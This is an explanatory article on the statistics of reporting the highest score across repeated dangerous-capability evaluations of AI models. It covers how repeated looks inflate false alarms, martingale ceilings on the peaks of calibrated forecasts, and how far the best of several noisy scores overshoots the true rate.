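# Reporting the highest score across repeated AI evaluations without inflating false alarms

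## Why the highest of many test results raises false alarms

Companies that build large AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. They test the same model many times, during and after training, and the highest result is often the one that draws attention. The more results there are, the higher the best one tends to be, even if the model's ability never changes, so a score that would be surprising from one test may be ordinary as the highest of twelve. The mathematics for handling this comes from probability theory and from sequential testing, the branch of statistics for data that people inspect while it is still arriving.

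### Dangerous capabilities and thresholds

Tests for harmful abilities are called dangerous-capability evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes evaluations as structured tests of what a model can do in a given domain, followed by an analysis of the results. Some are sets of questions about laboratory work, and others are exercises in which the model must break into a practice computer system. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests in chemistry and biology, describes them as a key component of AI companies' safety policies and of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

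Most of those policies use capability thresholds, which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) ranks as the most common approach. A capability threshold is a level of true ability above which a developer's policy calls for action, usually stronger safeguards. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), the reason for using one is that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than the risk it poses, although they are an imperfect proxy for that risk.

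Anthropic (2026) sets its CB-1 threshold at the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons, and treats its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having that ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets it if, given suitable tools and access, it can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them in a wide range of well-defended systems, without step-by-step human direction.

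Both thresholds are described in words, and no test measures them directly, so a developer has to choose tests whose scores stand in for the described ability and decide which scores count. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of evaluations for the High and Critical thresholds in biology. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a laboratory-troubleshooting test in which a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, but a score above 60% would be only minor evidence that the model has that skill.

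### Why one model gets tested many times

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which predates most of these policies, urged developers to assess their models for dangerous capabilities during training and immediately after it. Developers can save copies of a model, called snapshots, at different points in training and test each one. For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) lists several snapshots of each model with safety training, several without it, and the final release candidates. Anthropic tested them with and without extended reasoning where possible, and generally repeated every evaluation on every snapshot. Testing just two snapshots with safety training, two without it, and one release candidate, each in both modes, would give ten results per evaluation for a single model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) also describes safety evaluations throughout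 training.

Testers also produce more results when they vary elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and number of attempts they use to bring out what a model can do. These choices can change scores considerably. In another invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a model's mean score is 47.3% in the standard set-up, 52.6% with more scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools), and 63.7% when the model also gets more resources and only the best of five answers counts. A template safety policy from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, commits developers to trying several scaffolds to avoid underestimating a model.

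A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each task. A result labelled pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares what developers disclose, lists pass@12 for some cyber exercises, pass@5 for a virology test and often pass@1 for tests of self-improvement. If a model succeeds on 40% of its attempts at a task, independently each time, it succeeds at least once in five attempts 92% of the time. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so a threshold has to specify how many attempts it allows.

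Testers also collect more data, particularly after a borderline result. OpenAI first judged that its model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, then ran more evaluations and concluded that it did. More testing is a sensible response to doubt, but it complicates the statistics in two ways. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a test designed for a fixed number of questions loses its error guarantee once testers can decide when to stop after seeing the data. Adding new questions to a benchmark also changes what it measures, so *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) restarts the evidence for each version of the benchmark and ties every claim to the version that produced it.

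### Twelve snapshots and an alarm at 25

Suppose a developer wants an alarm to go off when a model's true success rate on a certain class of tasks is above 40%. The true rate is the share of all tasks in the class that the model would get right. Nobody can observe that, so the developer tests the model on a sample of 50 questions. If the true rate is 40%, the model gets 20 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 3.5 questions. An alarm at any score above 20 would go off 44% of the time by luck, so the developer sets it at 25 or more correct.

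Each inspection of a result that could set off the alarm is a look. The null hypothesis is the unexciting assumption that a test tries to overturn, in this case that the true rate is no higher than 40%. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as high as the observed one if the null hypothesis holds, worked out for the case most favourable to high scores, a true rate of exactly 40%. If X is the number of correct answers, a score of 25 has the p-value

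P(X ≥ 25) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.4^k × 0.6^(50−k), summed over k from 25 to 50, ≈ 0.098.

A false alarm is an alarm that goes off when no tested model's true ability is above the capability threshold. A single test of a model with a true rate of 40% gives a false alarm about 9.8% of the time. A miss is the opposite error, in which no alarm goes off even though at least one tested model's true ability is above the threshold. A snapshot with a true rate of 50% scores below 25 in 44% of tests, so a single test is not very sensitive.

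Now suppose the developer saves twelve snapshots and tests each on 50 fresh questions. Training has changed nothing that matters, so every snapshot has a true rate of exactly 40%. Each snapshot scores below 25 with probability 0.902, so all twelve do with probability 0.902^12, or about 0.29. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore about 71%, and the average number of false alarms is 1.2. A developer who plots the running maximum, the highest score so far, will see what looks like progress towards the threshold, because the running maximum can only stay level or rise.

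A stricter line helps less than one might expect:

| Independent looks, true rate 40% | Chance of a false alarm, line at 25 | Chance of a false alarm, line at 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 27% | 9% |
| 6 | 46% | 17% |
| 12 | 71% | 32% |
| 24 | 92% | 54% |

With the threshold at 27, a single test comfortably meets the customary 5% standard, but twelve tests still give a false alarm in almost a third of cases. The higher threshold also reduces sensitivity, so a single test now misses the snapshot with a true rate of 50% two times out of three.

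Two assumptions in the example raise the 71% figure. One is that the true rate is exactly at the threshold. If all twelve snapshots had a true rate of 35%, the line at 25 would give a false alarm in about 22% of cases. With a true rate of 30%, it would do so in about 3%. Repeated testing adds the most false alarms when the true rate is close to the threshold, which is also where the decision is hardest.

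The other assumption is that the test results are independent, which is why each test uses new questions. If the developer reuses the same 50 questions on similar snapshots, the scores tend to rise and fall together, which lowers the chance of a false alarm. If all twelve snapshots give identical answers, the chance is the same as with a single test.

Repeatedly checking a growing dataset raises more false alarms than a single check but fewer than the same number of independent checks, because each check shares most of its data with the last. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated six equally good models answering 2,000 questions and checked their ranking at 200 evenly spaced points, using methods meant for a single check at a 5% error rate. With 200 independent checks, at least one error would be practically certain. In the simulation, 30% to 51% of runs had an error, depending on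 the method, which is six to ten times the intended rate. A test built for repeated checking erred in 1.6% of runs.

### Why developers look at the maximum anyway

The developer could avoid this problem by pooling the twelve snapshots into one average over 600 questions and testing it once. The average would be precise, with a standard error of about two percentage points, but it could hide a single snapshot above the threshold. If eleven snapshots have a true rate of 20% and one has a true rate of 60%, the average true rate is 23%, well under the threshold, even though one snapshot is far above it. The rule of 25 or more correct answers catches that snapshot 94% of the time.

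Anthropic observed that some Claude 4 snapshots did better on weapons-related tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests, and it compiled the scores of all of them for the people deciding on safeguards. A threshold concerns what a model can do at its best, which an average over weaker snapshots or worse prompts may hide. McCaslin and colleagues add that a maximum may deserve disproportionate weight because a single dangerous answer about chemical or biological weapons could have serious consequences. The best run may also indicate what the model will do with better scaffolding, they write.

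*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats test results as estimates of a lower bound on what AI systems can do. A success shows that the ability is there, but a failure may only mean that the testers used a poor prompt. Some policies also base their rules on the highest score. Under the METR template, a model counts as below the general capability threshold only if it falls short of the listed score on every benchmark, so one high score puts it over.

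The argument from lower bounds is sound for a task that nobody could complete by chance, such as breaking into a well-defended system, but much weaker for a score on 50 questions. A high score reflects both ability and luck, and picking the highest selects for both. Better elicitation can raise the true success rate, but rerunning the same test on the same snapshot changes only the luck. The highest of twelve noisy scores is therefore larger, on average, than the highest of the twelve true rates, which is what the developer wants to know. The gap grows as the developer tries more configurations. In simulations for *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), a system's best score overstated its performance by 1.5 percentage points when chosen from three configurations and by 4.0 points when chosen from fifty.

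### Scores, forecasts and evidence

People report the maximum of three different quantities, and the 71% applies only to the noisy score. Each evaluation uses new questions, so the luck in one score is independent of the luck in earlier ones. With enough independent evaluations, the highest score so far will eventually reach any threshold, even a perfect score.

Unlike the highest score so far, a calibrated forecast probability should not be expected to rise on average as test results come in. A forecaster might keep updating the probability that a model will turn out to be above a capability threshold. Her forecasts are calibrated if events she gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. If her forecasts stay calibrated given everything she knows at each point, and she is now at 30%, a test result with an even chance of raising her forecast to 50% must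 otherwise lower it to 10% on average. If it didn't, she could predict the average direction of her next update and should already have changed her forecast.

A sequence like this, whose expected next value given everything known so far equals its present value, is called a martingale. Mathematicians use it to model a gambler's money in a fair game. Because possible rises must balance possible falls, the chance that the forecast ever reaches a given level has an upper limit, which stays the same however many times the forecast is checked. This limit depends on the forecasts being calibrated, which is harder to prove than to claim.

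The last quantity is a running measure of evidence against the null hypothesis. In the example, one such measure starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.25 after each correct answer and by 5/6 after each wrong one. Each factor is the probability of that answer at a true rate of 50% divided by its probability at 40% (0.5/0.4 and 0.5/0.6). If the true rate is 40%, the expected factor is 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.6 × 5/6 = 1, so the measure is a martingale and a ceiling applies to it too. If the true rate is 50%, the expected factor is about 1.04 per question, and the measure tends to grow as the questions continue.

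Unlike a separate score, this measure depends on all the results so far, because each new result multiplies its previous value. A lucky snapshot with 25 correct answers, enough for an alarm under the developer's rule, raises it from 1 to only 2.8. If the next snapshot has an ordinary 20 correct answers, that result multiplies the measure by 0.37, returning it to about 1. The running maximum stays at 2.8, even though the second result has offset the evidence from the first.

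## How high a calibrated forecast climbs before the answer is known

Suppose a developer plans a large final evaluation to settle whether a new model is above the capability threshold, and asks a forecaster how likely the model is to be above it. She gives an opening forecast, p0, before any results arrive, and a new forecast after each smaller evaluation during training. After the final evaluation, her forecast becomes 1 if the model is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Her peak is the highest forecast in the whole sequence. If she starts at 5% and later reaches 50%, people will remember the 50%, so the developer needs to know how often a good forecaster reaches 50% by chance.

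### Calibration at each point and along the whole path

The answer depends on what kind of calibration she has. Her forecasts are pointwise calibrated if, at each evaluation taken on its own, her probabilities match how often models turn out to be above the threshold. They are sequentially calibrated if this stays true among models with the same history of results. Each forecast then equals the probability of the event (the model being above the threshold) given everything she has learned so far:

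p_k = P(event | all results up to evaluation k).

Sequential calibration makes the forecasts a martingale, which means the forecaster's current forecast equals the average of the forecasts she might make after the next evaluation, weighted by their probabilities.

Denain and Steinhardt illustrate the point with rain forecasts in *Beliefs Across Time*, a lecture on forecasting. Someone who gives Friday an 80% chance of rain every Monday and a 20% chance every Tuesday cannot be calibrated on both days, because the same Fridays would have to be wet both 80% and 20% of the time. The forecaster could be calibrated on both days if they said 50% every Monday, then 60% on half the Tuesdays and 40% on the other half.

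### A ceiling on the peak

Pick a level x above the opening forecast, and suppose the forecaster stops the first time her forecast reaches x or more. Let q be the probability that she ever stops. When she stops, her forecast is at least x, and because she is sequentially calibrated, the event then happens at least a share x of the time. The probability that she stops and the event happens is therefore at least x × q. But the event has a probability of only p0 in total, so x × q cannot be larger than p0. Dividing by x gives

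P(peak ≥ x) ≤ p0/x.

A forecast that opens at 5% reaches 50% at most 10% of the time.

Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *The Blown Lead Paradox*, prove the same bound from the average forecast. A martingale stopped by a rule that uses no future information still has an average value of p0. If a share q of cases stop at x or above, they contribute at least x × q to that average, and the other cases cannot contribute less than zero, so q is at most p0/x. This result is a case of Ville's inequality, which also limits running measures of evidence.

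The bound does not grow with the number of evaluations, unlike the chance of a false alarm from a noisy score. The same 10% limit applies whether a sequentially calibrated forecaster updates twelve times or twelve thousand times. Pointwise calibration is not enough for the proof, because stopping at the first crossing selects histories in which the forecast has just climbed, and a pointwise calibrated forecaster may be systematically wrong in those cases.

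The bound becomes an equality if the forecast never skips a value on its way up. She then stops at exactly x, and for every event that happens, the forecast must pass through x before it reaches 1.

The same bound limits the average peak. The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 is the area under the curve that gives its chance of reaching each level x. The chance is 1 for every level up to p0, because the forecast starts there, and at most p0/x for every level above it. Adding the two areas gives

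E[peak] ≤ p0 + ∫ p0/x dx (from p0 to 1) = p0(1 + ln(1/p0)).

If p0 is 5%, then 1/p0 is 20, whose natural logarithm is about 3, so the average peak can be almost 20%, four times the opening forecast. This average includes the one case in twenty in which the event happens and the peak is 100%. The typical peak is lower. If the forecast moves smoothly, half of all such forecasts never get above 10%. *Pathwise Martingale Inequalities*, a page of notes on probability theory, also bounds the average maximum by integrating over the level. Its general inequality, applied to the forecast divided by p0, gives a limit of about 32% here. The 20% limit is tighter because it uses the fact that a probability cannot exceed 1.

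| Opening forecast | Chance of reaching 50%, at most | Chance of reaching 90%, at most | Average peak, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.6% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 11% | 33% |
| 20% | 40% | 22% | 52% |

Everything in the table depends on the opening forecast, so the developer has to write it down before the results come in. If the developer starts recording only after a forecast has risen to 20%, the chance that it later reaches 50% can be as high as 40%.

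### Twenty forecasts and sixteen candidates

A developer may have many such forecasts running at once, for different models or different kinds of harm. If twenty forecasts each open at 5%, about two may touch 50% on average, and one of the twenty events will happen on average. These averages hold even if the forecasts depend on one another. If they are independent, the chance that at least one touches 50% can be as high as 88%. A forecast that rose to 50% and came back down is therefore ordinary in a set of twenty.

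Aldous (2013), in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*, makes a similar count for elections. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay 100 if a given event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so the price serves as a rough consensus probability. Suppose several candidates are competing for one nomination, all their prices start below some level b, and a trader buys one contract on each candidate when the price reaches b. If N candidates reach b, the trader pays b × N and receives 100, because exactly one candidate wins. In a fair market the average gain is zero, so the average value of N must be 100/b. For example, an average of five candidates should reach a price of 20, although only one can win.

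Most commentators thought the 2012 race for the Republican presidential nomination was unusual because so many candidates rose and fell. Aldous looked at the highest price each of the sixteen leading candidates reached on the Intrade market. Theory predicted that three would reach 33.3, and three did (Mitt Romney, Rick Perry and Newt Gingrich). It also correctly predicted that five would reach 20. Somewhat more candidates than predicted reached the lower prices. Nine reached 16.6, compared with a predicted six, and ten reached 12.5, compared with a predicted eight.

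Aldous suggests one reason why low prices may be too high. Anyone who sells a contract at 3 has to deposit 97 to cover a possible loss, so even a trader who is certain that a candidate will lose may not bother to sell. A single race is also a weak test, particularly since the same candidates are counted at every level. Still, this race shows how easily people mistake an ordinary number of rises and falls for a strange one. Aldous knows of no satisfactory argument that market prices must behave like martingales, so he treats the idea as a hypothesis to check against data.

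### Peaks of forecasts that did not come true

After the final evaluation finds a model below the threshold, someone may look back and ask why the forecast was once at 50%. To judge that peak, the developer needs the distribution of peaks among forecasts of events that did not happen. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner derive it for smooth paths:

P(peak ≥ x | the event does not happen) = (p0/(1 − p0)) × ((1 − x)/x).

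A forecast that opens at p0 and follows a smooth path has a p0/x chance of reaching x. This includes the p0 chance that the event happens, since the forecast then passes x on its way to 1. The remaining p0/x − p0 is the chance that the forecast reaches x but the event does not happen. Dividing this by 1 − p0, the probability that the event does not happen, gives the formula. When the event does not happen, a forecast that opened at 5% has a 21% chance of having touched 20%, a 5.3% chance of having touched 50%, and a 0.6% chance of having touched 90%. Its average peak is about 16%.

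Forecasts about AI models do not move smoothly. They jump when an evaluation comes in, and there may be only a few evaluations. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner show that jumps lower the chance of a high peak by exactly two amounts. Write τ for the evaluation at which the forecast first reaches x, p_τ for the forecast at that moment, and N for the final evaluation. The amounts to subtract from the formula are

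C1 = E[(p_τ − x) × 1{τ < N}] / (x(1 − p0)),

C2 = (1 − x) × P(τ = N) / (x(1 − p0)),

where 1{τ < N} equals 1 if the forecast reached x before the final evaluation and 0 otherwise. C1 measures overshoot, which occurs when a forecast leaps past x instead of landing on it. C2 covers forecasts that stay below x until the answer itself takes them to 1.

Suppose a single preliminary evaluation raises the forecast from 5% to 60% with probability 1/12 and otherwise lowers it to zero. For x = 50%, the smooth formula gives 5.3%. The forecast overshoots 50% by ten percentage points, which makes C1 equal to 1.8% and leaves a 3.5% chance that a failed forecast reached 50%. With no preliminary evaluation, the forecast stays at 5% until the answer arrives, so C2 equals the whole 5.3% and no failed forecast reaches 50%.

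Both amounts reduce the chance, so the smooth formula gives an upper limit for any real sequence of evaluations. If a forecaster has more high peaks among her failures than the formula allows, and chance cannot explain the excess, her forecasts are not sequentially calibrated. Having fewer does not prove skill, because infrequent updates also reduce the number of high peaks. When Pipping-Gamón and Wyner simulated calibrated forecasts and kept fewer of the updates, extreme peaks became rarer.

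### A test on football and basketball

Pipping-Gamón and Wyner tested the law on the live win probabilities that the broadcaster ESPN publishes during American football (NFL) and basketball (NBA) games. In November 2019, the Chicago Bulls led the Los Angeles Lakers by 18 points and ESPN gave them a 96.9% chance of winning, but they lost. Fans picked out this game because the Bulls lost and then searched its history for the team's highest win probability, so it is misleading to call the loss a 3.1% event.

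In a game between two teams, one of them always loses, so the law has to cover both possibilities. If the first team opens with probability p0, the chance that it loses after touching x is p0(1 − x)/x. For the other team the chance is (1 − p0)(1 − x)/x. Adding them removes p0 and leaves

P(loser's peak ≥ x) = 1/x − 1,

for any x at or above the favourite's opening probability. A losing team should therefore have touched 90% in about 11% of games, however well the forecasts work. For the Bulls' peak of 96.9% the figure is 3.2%, which is unusual but bound to occur many times over a few seasons.

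The data covered 1,848 NFL and 8,276 NBA regular-season games from 2018 to 2024. For each game, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner calculated how extreme the loser's peak win probability was for a calibrated forecast with the same opening probability. They then counted the games in the most extreme 10% of that distribution, which for most games means a peak of about 91% or more.

| League | Games in the most extreme 10% | Games in the most extreme 5% | Games in the most extreme 1% |
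|---|---|---|---|
| NFL | 8.5% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| NBA | 12.7% | 6.3% | 1.1% |

The NFL figures are consistent with the law. The NBA had too many extreme peaks, with an excess of 2.7 percentage points in the 10% group (95% interval 1.4 to 4.0) and 1.3 points in the 5% group (0.4 to 2.3), but no clear excess in the most extreme 1%. ESPN updates its forecasts in steps, which tends to hide peaks, so the steps cannot explain the excess and may have made it look smaller. A few faulty records cannot explain it either, because the result barely changed after leaving out the 16 NBA games in which the feed had at some point given the eventual loser a 100% chance.

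Pipping-Gamón and Wyner also ran a conventional calibration check, which found little wrong. They compared forecasts with results at twenty fixed points in the game, sorting the games at each point into up to ten groups by win probability. Only 2 of 196 groups showed a clear discrepancy in the NBA, compared with 8 of 197 in the NFL, yet it was the NBA forecasts that had too many extreme peaks. The NBA forecasts may still have been miscalibrated at fixed times, since each group contained only about 830 games and an error of a few percentage points could have gone unnoticed. But the results do show that a forecaster can pass the usual check and still produce too many high peaks.

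The discrepancy was already visible when a forecast first crossed 95%, the moment the proof of the ceiling depends on. NBA teams that had just crossed 95% lost 6.5% of the time, while the forecasts implied 4.2%. In the NFL, the figures were 4.6% and 3.3%, a difference that chance could explain. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner do not identify the cause in the NBA. It could be the forecasting model, the information it uses, or the way ESPN turns its output into published numbers.

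### Why the current forecast is the one to act on

When a sequentially calibrated forecast reaches 90%, the event has a 90% chance of happening. If the event happens, the forecast rises to 100%, and so does its peak. A final peak of exactly 90% can therefore occur only when the event did not happen. This is not a sign of poor forecasting, because the 90% success rate applies to all forecasts that reach 90%, including those that later rise to 100%.

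While the question is still open, the running maximum gives no information beyond the current forecast. Suppose a forecast starts at 5%, rises to 50% after a strong result on a virology test, and falls to 12% after a more careful follow-up. The 12% already takes both results into account, so anyone who acts on the 50% is ignoring the follow-up.

Acting at a low probability may be justified, because missing a dangerous capability could be far worse than a false alarm. In that case, the developer should set a lower threshold, such as 10%, and apply it to the current forecast. Acting on an old peak makes the developer more cautious about models whose forecasts happened to swing, even if those models are now no more likely to be dangerous.

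Sounding an alarm when the forecast first reaches a chosen level is still sensible, because the forecast is current at that moment. If the level is 50%, no more than half of the alarms will be false in the long run. At that level, if the opening forecast is 5%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the forecaster updates. After the alarm, whether to keep extra safeguards depends on later forecasts and on the cost of removing and restoring the safeguards.

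The law for failed forecasts requires a final evaluation that gives a definite answer, because otherwise nobody knows which forecasts failed. Such an evaluation may not exist for a capability that a policy describes only in words. The ceiling of p0/x still holds without one, because it applies to any sequence of probabilities that is a martingale. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner note that outcomes other than a clear yes or no would need different arguments.

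### Forecasters who forget earlier results

The ceiling fails if forecasters ignore what earlier evaluations found, even if each forecast is calibrated on its own. *Bounds on the probability of radically different opinions* (Burdzy and Pitman, 2019) describes a construction that shows how badly it can fail, adapted here to evaluations. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous and goes through twenty evaluations. If it is dangerous, all twenty come out positive. If it is safe, exactly one does, with each equally likely to be the one.

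A different analyst reads each evaluation and sees none of the others. A positive result has probability 0.05 + 0.95/20, or 9.75%, and the model is dangerous in 0.05/0.0975, or 51%, of those cases. An analyst who sees a positive result therefore forecasts 51%, one who sees a negative result forecasts zero, and all of them are calibrated. But every model produces at least one positive result, so the highest of the twenty forecasts is always 51% and can't distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

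A single forecaster who reads the evaluations in order does much better. If the first result is negative, she knows the model is safe and her forecast stays at zero. If it is positive, her forecast rises to 51%, and the next evaluation shows whether the model is safe. She reaches 51% only 9.75% of the time, which equals the upper limit p0/x.

For forecasters who forget, adding up the chances at each look gives a simple limit. Each forecast on its own reaches x with probability at most p0/x, so the chance that at least one does over T looks is at most T × p0/x. With four looks, an average forecast of 5% and a level of 50%, the limit is 40% instead of 10%. With ten looks it is 100%, which is uninformative.

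This sum counts the dangerous models once for every look. Counting them only once gives a better limit,

P(highest forecast ≥ x) ≤ p0 + T × p0(1 − x)/x,

which comes to 25% for four looks. Burdzy and Pitman's construction reaches this limit exactly, so nothing tighter can hold in general. They also give a limit on the average of the highest forecast. With twenty forecasts of a 5% event it is 52.5%, against 20% for one sequentially calibrated forecaster.

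Companies are more likely to have several teams that each remember their own results but don't read one another's. Cichomski and Osękowski (2022), in *Doob's estimate for coherent random variables and maximal operators on trees*, study this intermediate case, with k separate streams that each only gain information over time. An inequality in their proof leads to the same formula with k in place of T. If a biology team, a cyber team and two outside testers all forecast the same 5% event, the chance that at least one of them ever reaches 50% can be as high as 25%, whether each team updates once or a hundred times. Their main result is that the root-mean-square size of the peak can be up to 1 + √k times that of the final outcome, which is a factor of two for one stream and three for four.

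The false alarm rate therefore depends on how many separate streams feed into the maximum. Having one forecaster combine all the results fixes this. Reporting the highest forecast from any team brings back the inflated false alarm rate that sequential calibration had removed.

### Forecasters who overreact

A forecaster who remembers everything can still reach high forecasts too often if she reacts too strongly to new results. Suppose a positive result on some evaluation should raise her forecast from 5% to 20%, and a negative one should lower it to 1.25%. Positive results occur 20% of the time, so the correct forecasts still average 5%. If she instead goes to 50% after each positive result, her forecast reaches 50% in at least 20% of cases, twice the 10% ceiling, and the event happens in only a fifth of those cases.

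If a forecaster overreacts, her forecasts tend to fall back after they rise, so overreaction can be detected without knowing the final answer. Test scores often fall back too, because a lucky score is usually followed by a more ordinary one, but forecasts should not. A commenter in *More on martingale property of probabilistic forecasts*, a blog discussion of American election models, points out that opinion polls drift back towards their usual level and that a good forecast allows for this in advance.

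Denain and Steinhardt give two limits on how much a calibrated forecast can move. First, the squares of its changes add up to at most p0(1 − p0) on average, where p0 is the opening forecast. For an opening forecast of 5%, that limit is 0.0475. The overreacting forecaster's total averages about 0.10 if the answer arrives immediately after that one evaluation. Second, the chance that a calibrated forecast moves between 20% or less and 80% or more at least ten times, counting both directions, is below one in a million.

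Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, also treat too much or too little total movement as a sign of a faulty model. They propose a filter that corrects the movement of published forecasts and lowers their mean squared error without rebuilding the underlying model. They apply it to forecasts of professional basketball games.

Judging a single forecaster from a single question is harder. Some participants in the election discussion argued that nobody can tell from a list of numbers whether it is a martingale, because that depends on what the forecaster knew and believed at each point. Others replied that forecasts which keep jumping between 1% and 99% are hard to reconcile with any sensible model of the world. Both are right, but one question is enough to identify only very wild forecasts, and detecting ordinary overreaction requires many questions.

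Denain and Steinhardt suggest using the martingale property to decide how far to trust forecasting platforms such as Metaculus before their questions resolve, and a developer could do the same with its own forecasts about AI models. The simplest version is to count how many forecasts reach 50%. If twenty independent forecasts start at 5% and are sequentially calibrated, five or more will reach 50% no more than about 4% of the time, so a count of five would be good reason for suspicion. But if overreaction doubles each forecast's chance of reaching 50% to 20%, the count reaches five only 37% of the time. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner found a much smaller excess in the NBA, 2.7 percentage points, but they had more than 8,000 games to work with.

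## How far the best of several noisy scores overshoots

A test score is the model's true success rate plus a sampling error, not a forecast. The error depends on which questions were in the test and on the model's luck in answering them. Each test on fresh questions has a new error, so successive scores don't form a martingale.

The ceiling on the peak of a forecast therefore doesn't apply to test scores. If it applied to the earlier example, where every snapshot has a true rate of 40%, the chance that any snapshot scores 50% or more would be at most 40/50, or 80%. With 24 snapshots the chance is 92%, and it approaches 100% as the developer adds more.

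### The average highest score

The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is √(0.4 × 0.6/50) on a test of 50 questions, or 6.9 percentage points. Sampling errors of this kind roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If Φ(x) is the probability that one such error is below x standard errors, the largest of k independent errors is below x with probability Φ(x)^k, because all k of them must be. Let m_k be the average of that largest error, in standard errors. Then

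average highest score ≈ true rate + m_k × standard error.

| Independent looks (k) | m_k | √(2 ln k) | Average highest score, true rate 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40.0% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 48.1% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 50.7% |
| 12 | 1.63 | 2.23 | 51.3% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 52.9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 57.4% |

The best of twelve snapshots scores about 51% on average, although none has a true rate above 40%. That average is above the developer's alarm line of 25 correct answers. The highest score also varies less than a single score, with a standard deviation of about four points instead of seven. If another team repeated the exercise with new questions, its best score would probably be close to 51% too, and the two teams could easily mistake their agreement for evidence that the best snapshot's true rate is about 51%.

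The third column of the table, √(2 ln k), is a common approximation to m_k. For any t > 0, exp(t × largest error) is at most the sum of exp(t × error) over all k errors, and each term in that sum averages exp(t²/2). The exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials, so exp(t × m_k) ≤ k × exp(t²/2), which gives m_k ≤ (ln k)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln k), where it equals √(2 ln k). The approximation is therefore always too high, and for twelve looks it would put the average highest score at 55%. But the proof doesn't require independent errors, so this upper limit also holds when the errors are dependent.

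The average overshoot grows slowly with the number of snapshots. Going from 12 to 24 adds 2.2 points. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of questions, so a longer test can offset the effect of many extra snapshots. A developer who goes from 12 snapshots to 100 can keep the average overshoot at 11 points by testing each snapshot on about 120 questions instead of 50.

On widely used benchmarks the errors are smaller but still matter. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared developers' published scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its own results for the same models. Its standard errors for eight of those models ranged from 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a gap had to exceed roughly four to six points to count as significant. None of the top models' published scores differed significantly from Epoch AI's, and Epoch AI found no evidence that developers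 had inflated them by voting over many samples. But with a standard error of 2.2 points and independent errors, reporting the best of ten runs would add only 3.4 points on average, which this comparison could easily miss.

### Snapshots that answer the same questions

Developers normally rerun a benchmark with the same questions, so part of the sampling error is the same in every run. If several snapshots are equally able, only random variation in their answers can make one score higher than the others.

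The size of the common part depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. For equally able snapshots, the correlation between their errors is

ρ = Var(p_q) / (p(1 − p)),

where p is the true rate and p_q is the chance of a correct answer on question q. If the chance is 40% on every question, ρ is 0 and reusing the questions makes no difference. If the snapshots always get 40% of questions right and never the rest, ρ is 1 and all twelve scores are identical. If they get half the questions right 75% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, ρ is about 0.5.

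Correlation multiplies the average overshoot by √(1 − ρ). For twelve snapshots with a true rate of 40%, the normal approximation gives:

| Correlation between errors | Average highest score | Chance of a false alarm, line at 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 27% |
| 1 | 40% | 10% |

Even at a correlation of 0.8 between scores, the chance of a false alarm is almost three times that of a single test. Shared questions also remove most of the benefit of averaging. The average of twelve scores has a standard error of 2.0 points if the scores are independent, but 6.3 points if their correlation is 0.8, which is barely better than a single test.

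Reusing the questions does make comparisons between snapshots more precise. At a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference between two scores is 4.4 points, compared with 9.8 points for independent tests. This helps a developer find the best snapshot, but it does little to show how close that snapshot is to the capability threshold.

### A better setting or a luckier one

Every snapshot so far has had the same ability, so the whole overshoot has been luck. When elicitation settings differ, part of the highest score's lead can be real.

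Suppose a developer tries twelve elicitation settings on one model, each on 50 fresh questions. The settings' true rates average 40% and have a standard deviation of 6.9 points, the same as the sampling error. The scores then have a standard deviation of 9.8 points, and the highest one averages 56%. Half of the variance in the scores comes from real differences between settings, so on average half of the highest score's 16-point lead over the 40% average is real, and the setting with that score has an average true rate of 48%. The best of the twelve true rates averages 51%, but the setting with the best true rate doesn't always get the highest score.

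In this example, reporting 56% overstates what the chosen setting can do by eight points and what the best setting can do by five. Reporting the average of 40% would understate both. If τ is the standard deviation of the true rates and σ is the standard error, the real share of the lead is

τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If the settings' true rates varied twice as much as the sampling error, 80% of the lead would be real. The highest score would average 65%, and the chosen setting's true rate would average 60%. Retesting the chosen setting on fresh questions shows how much of its lead was luck.

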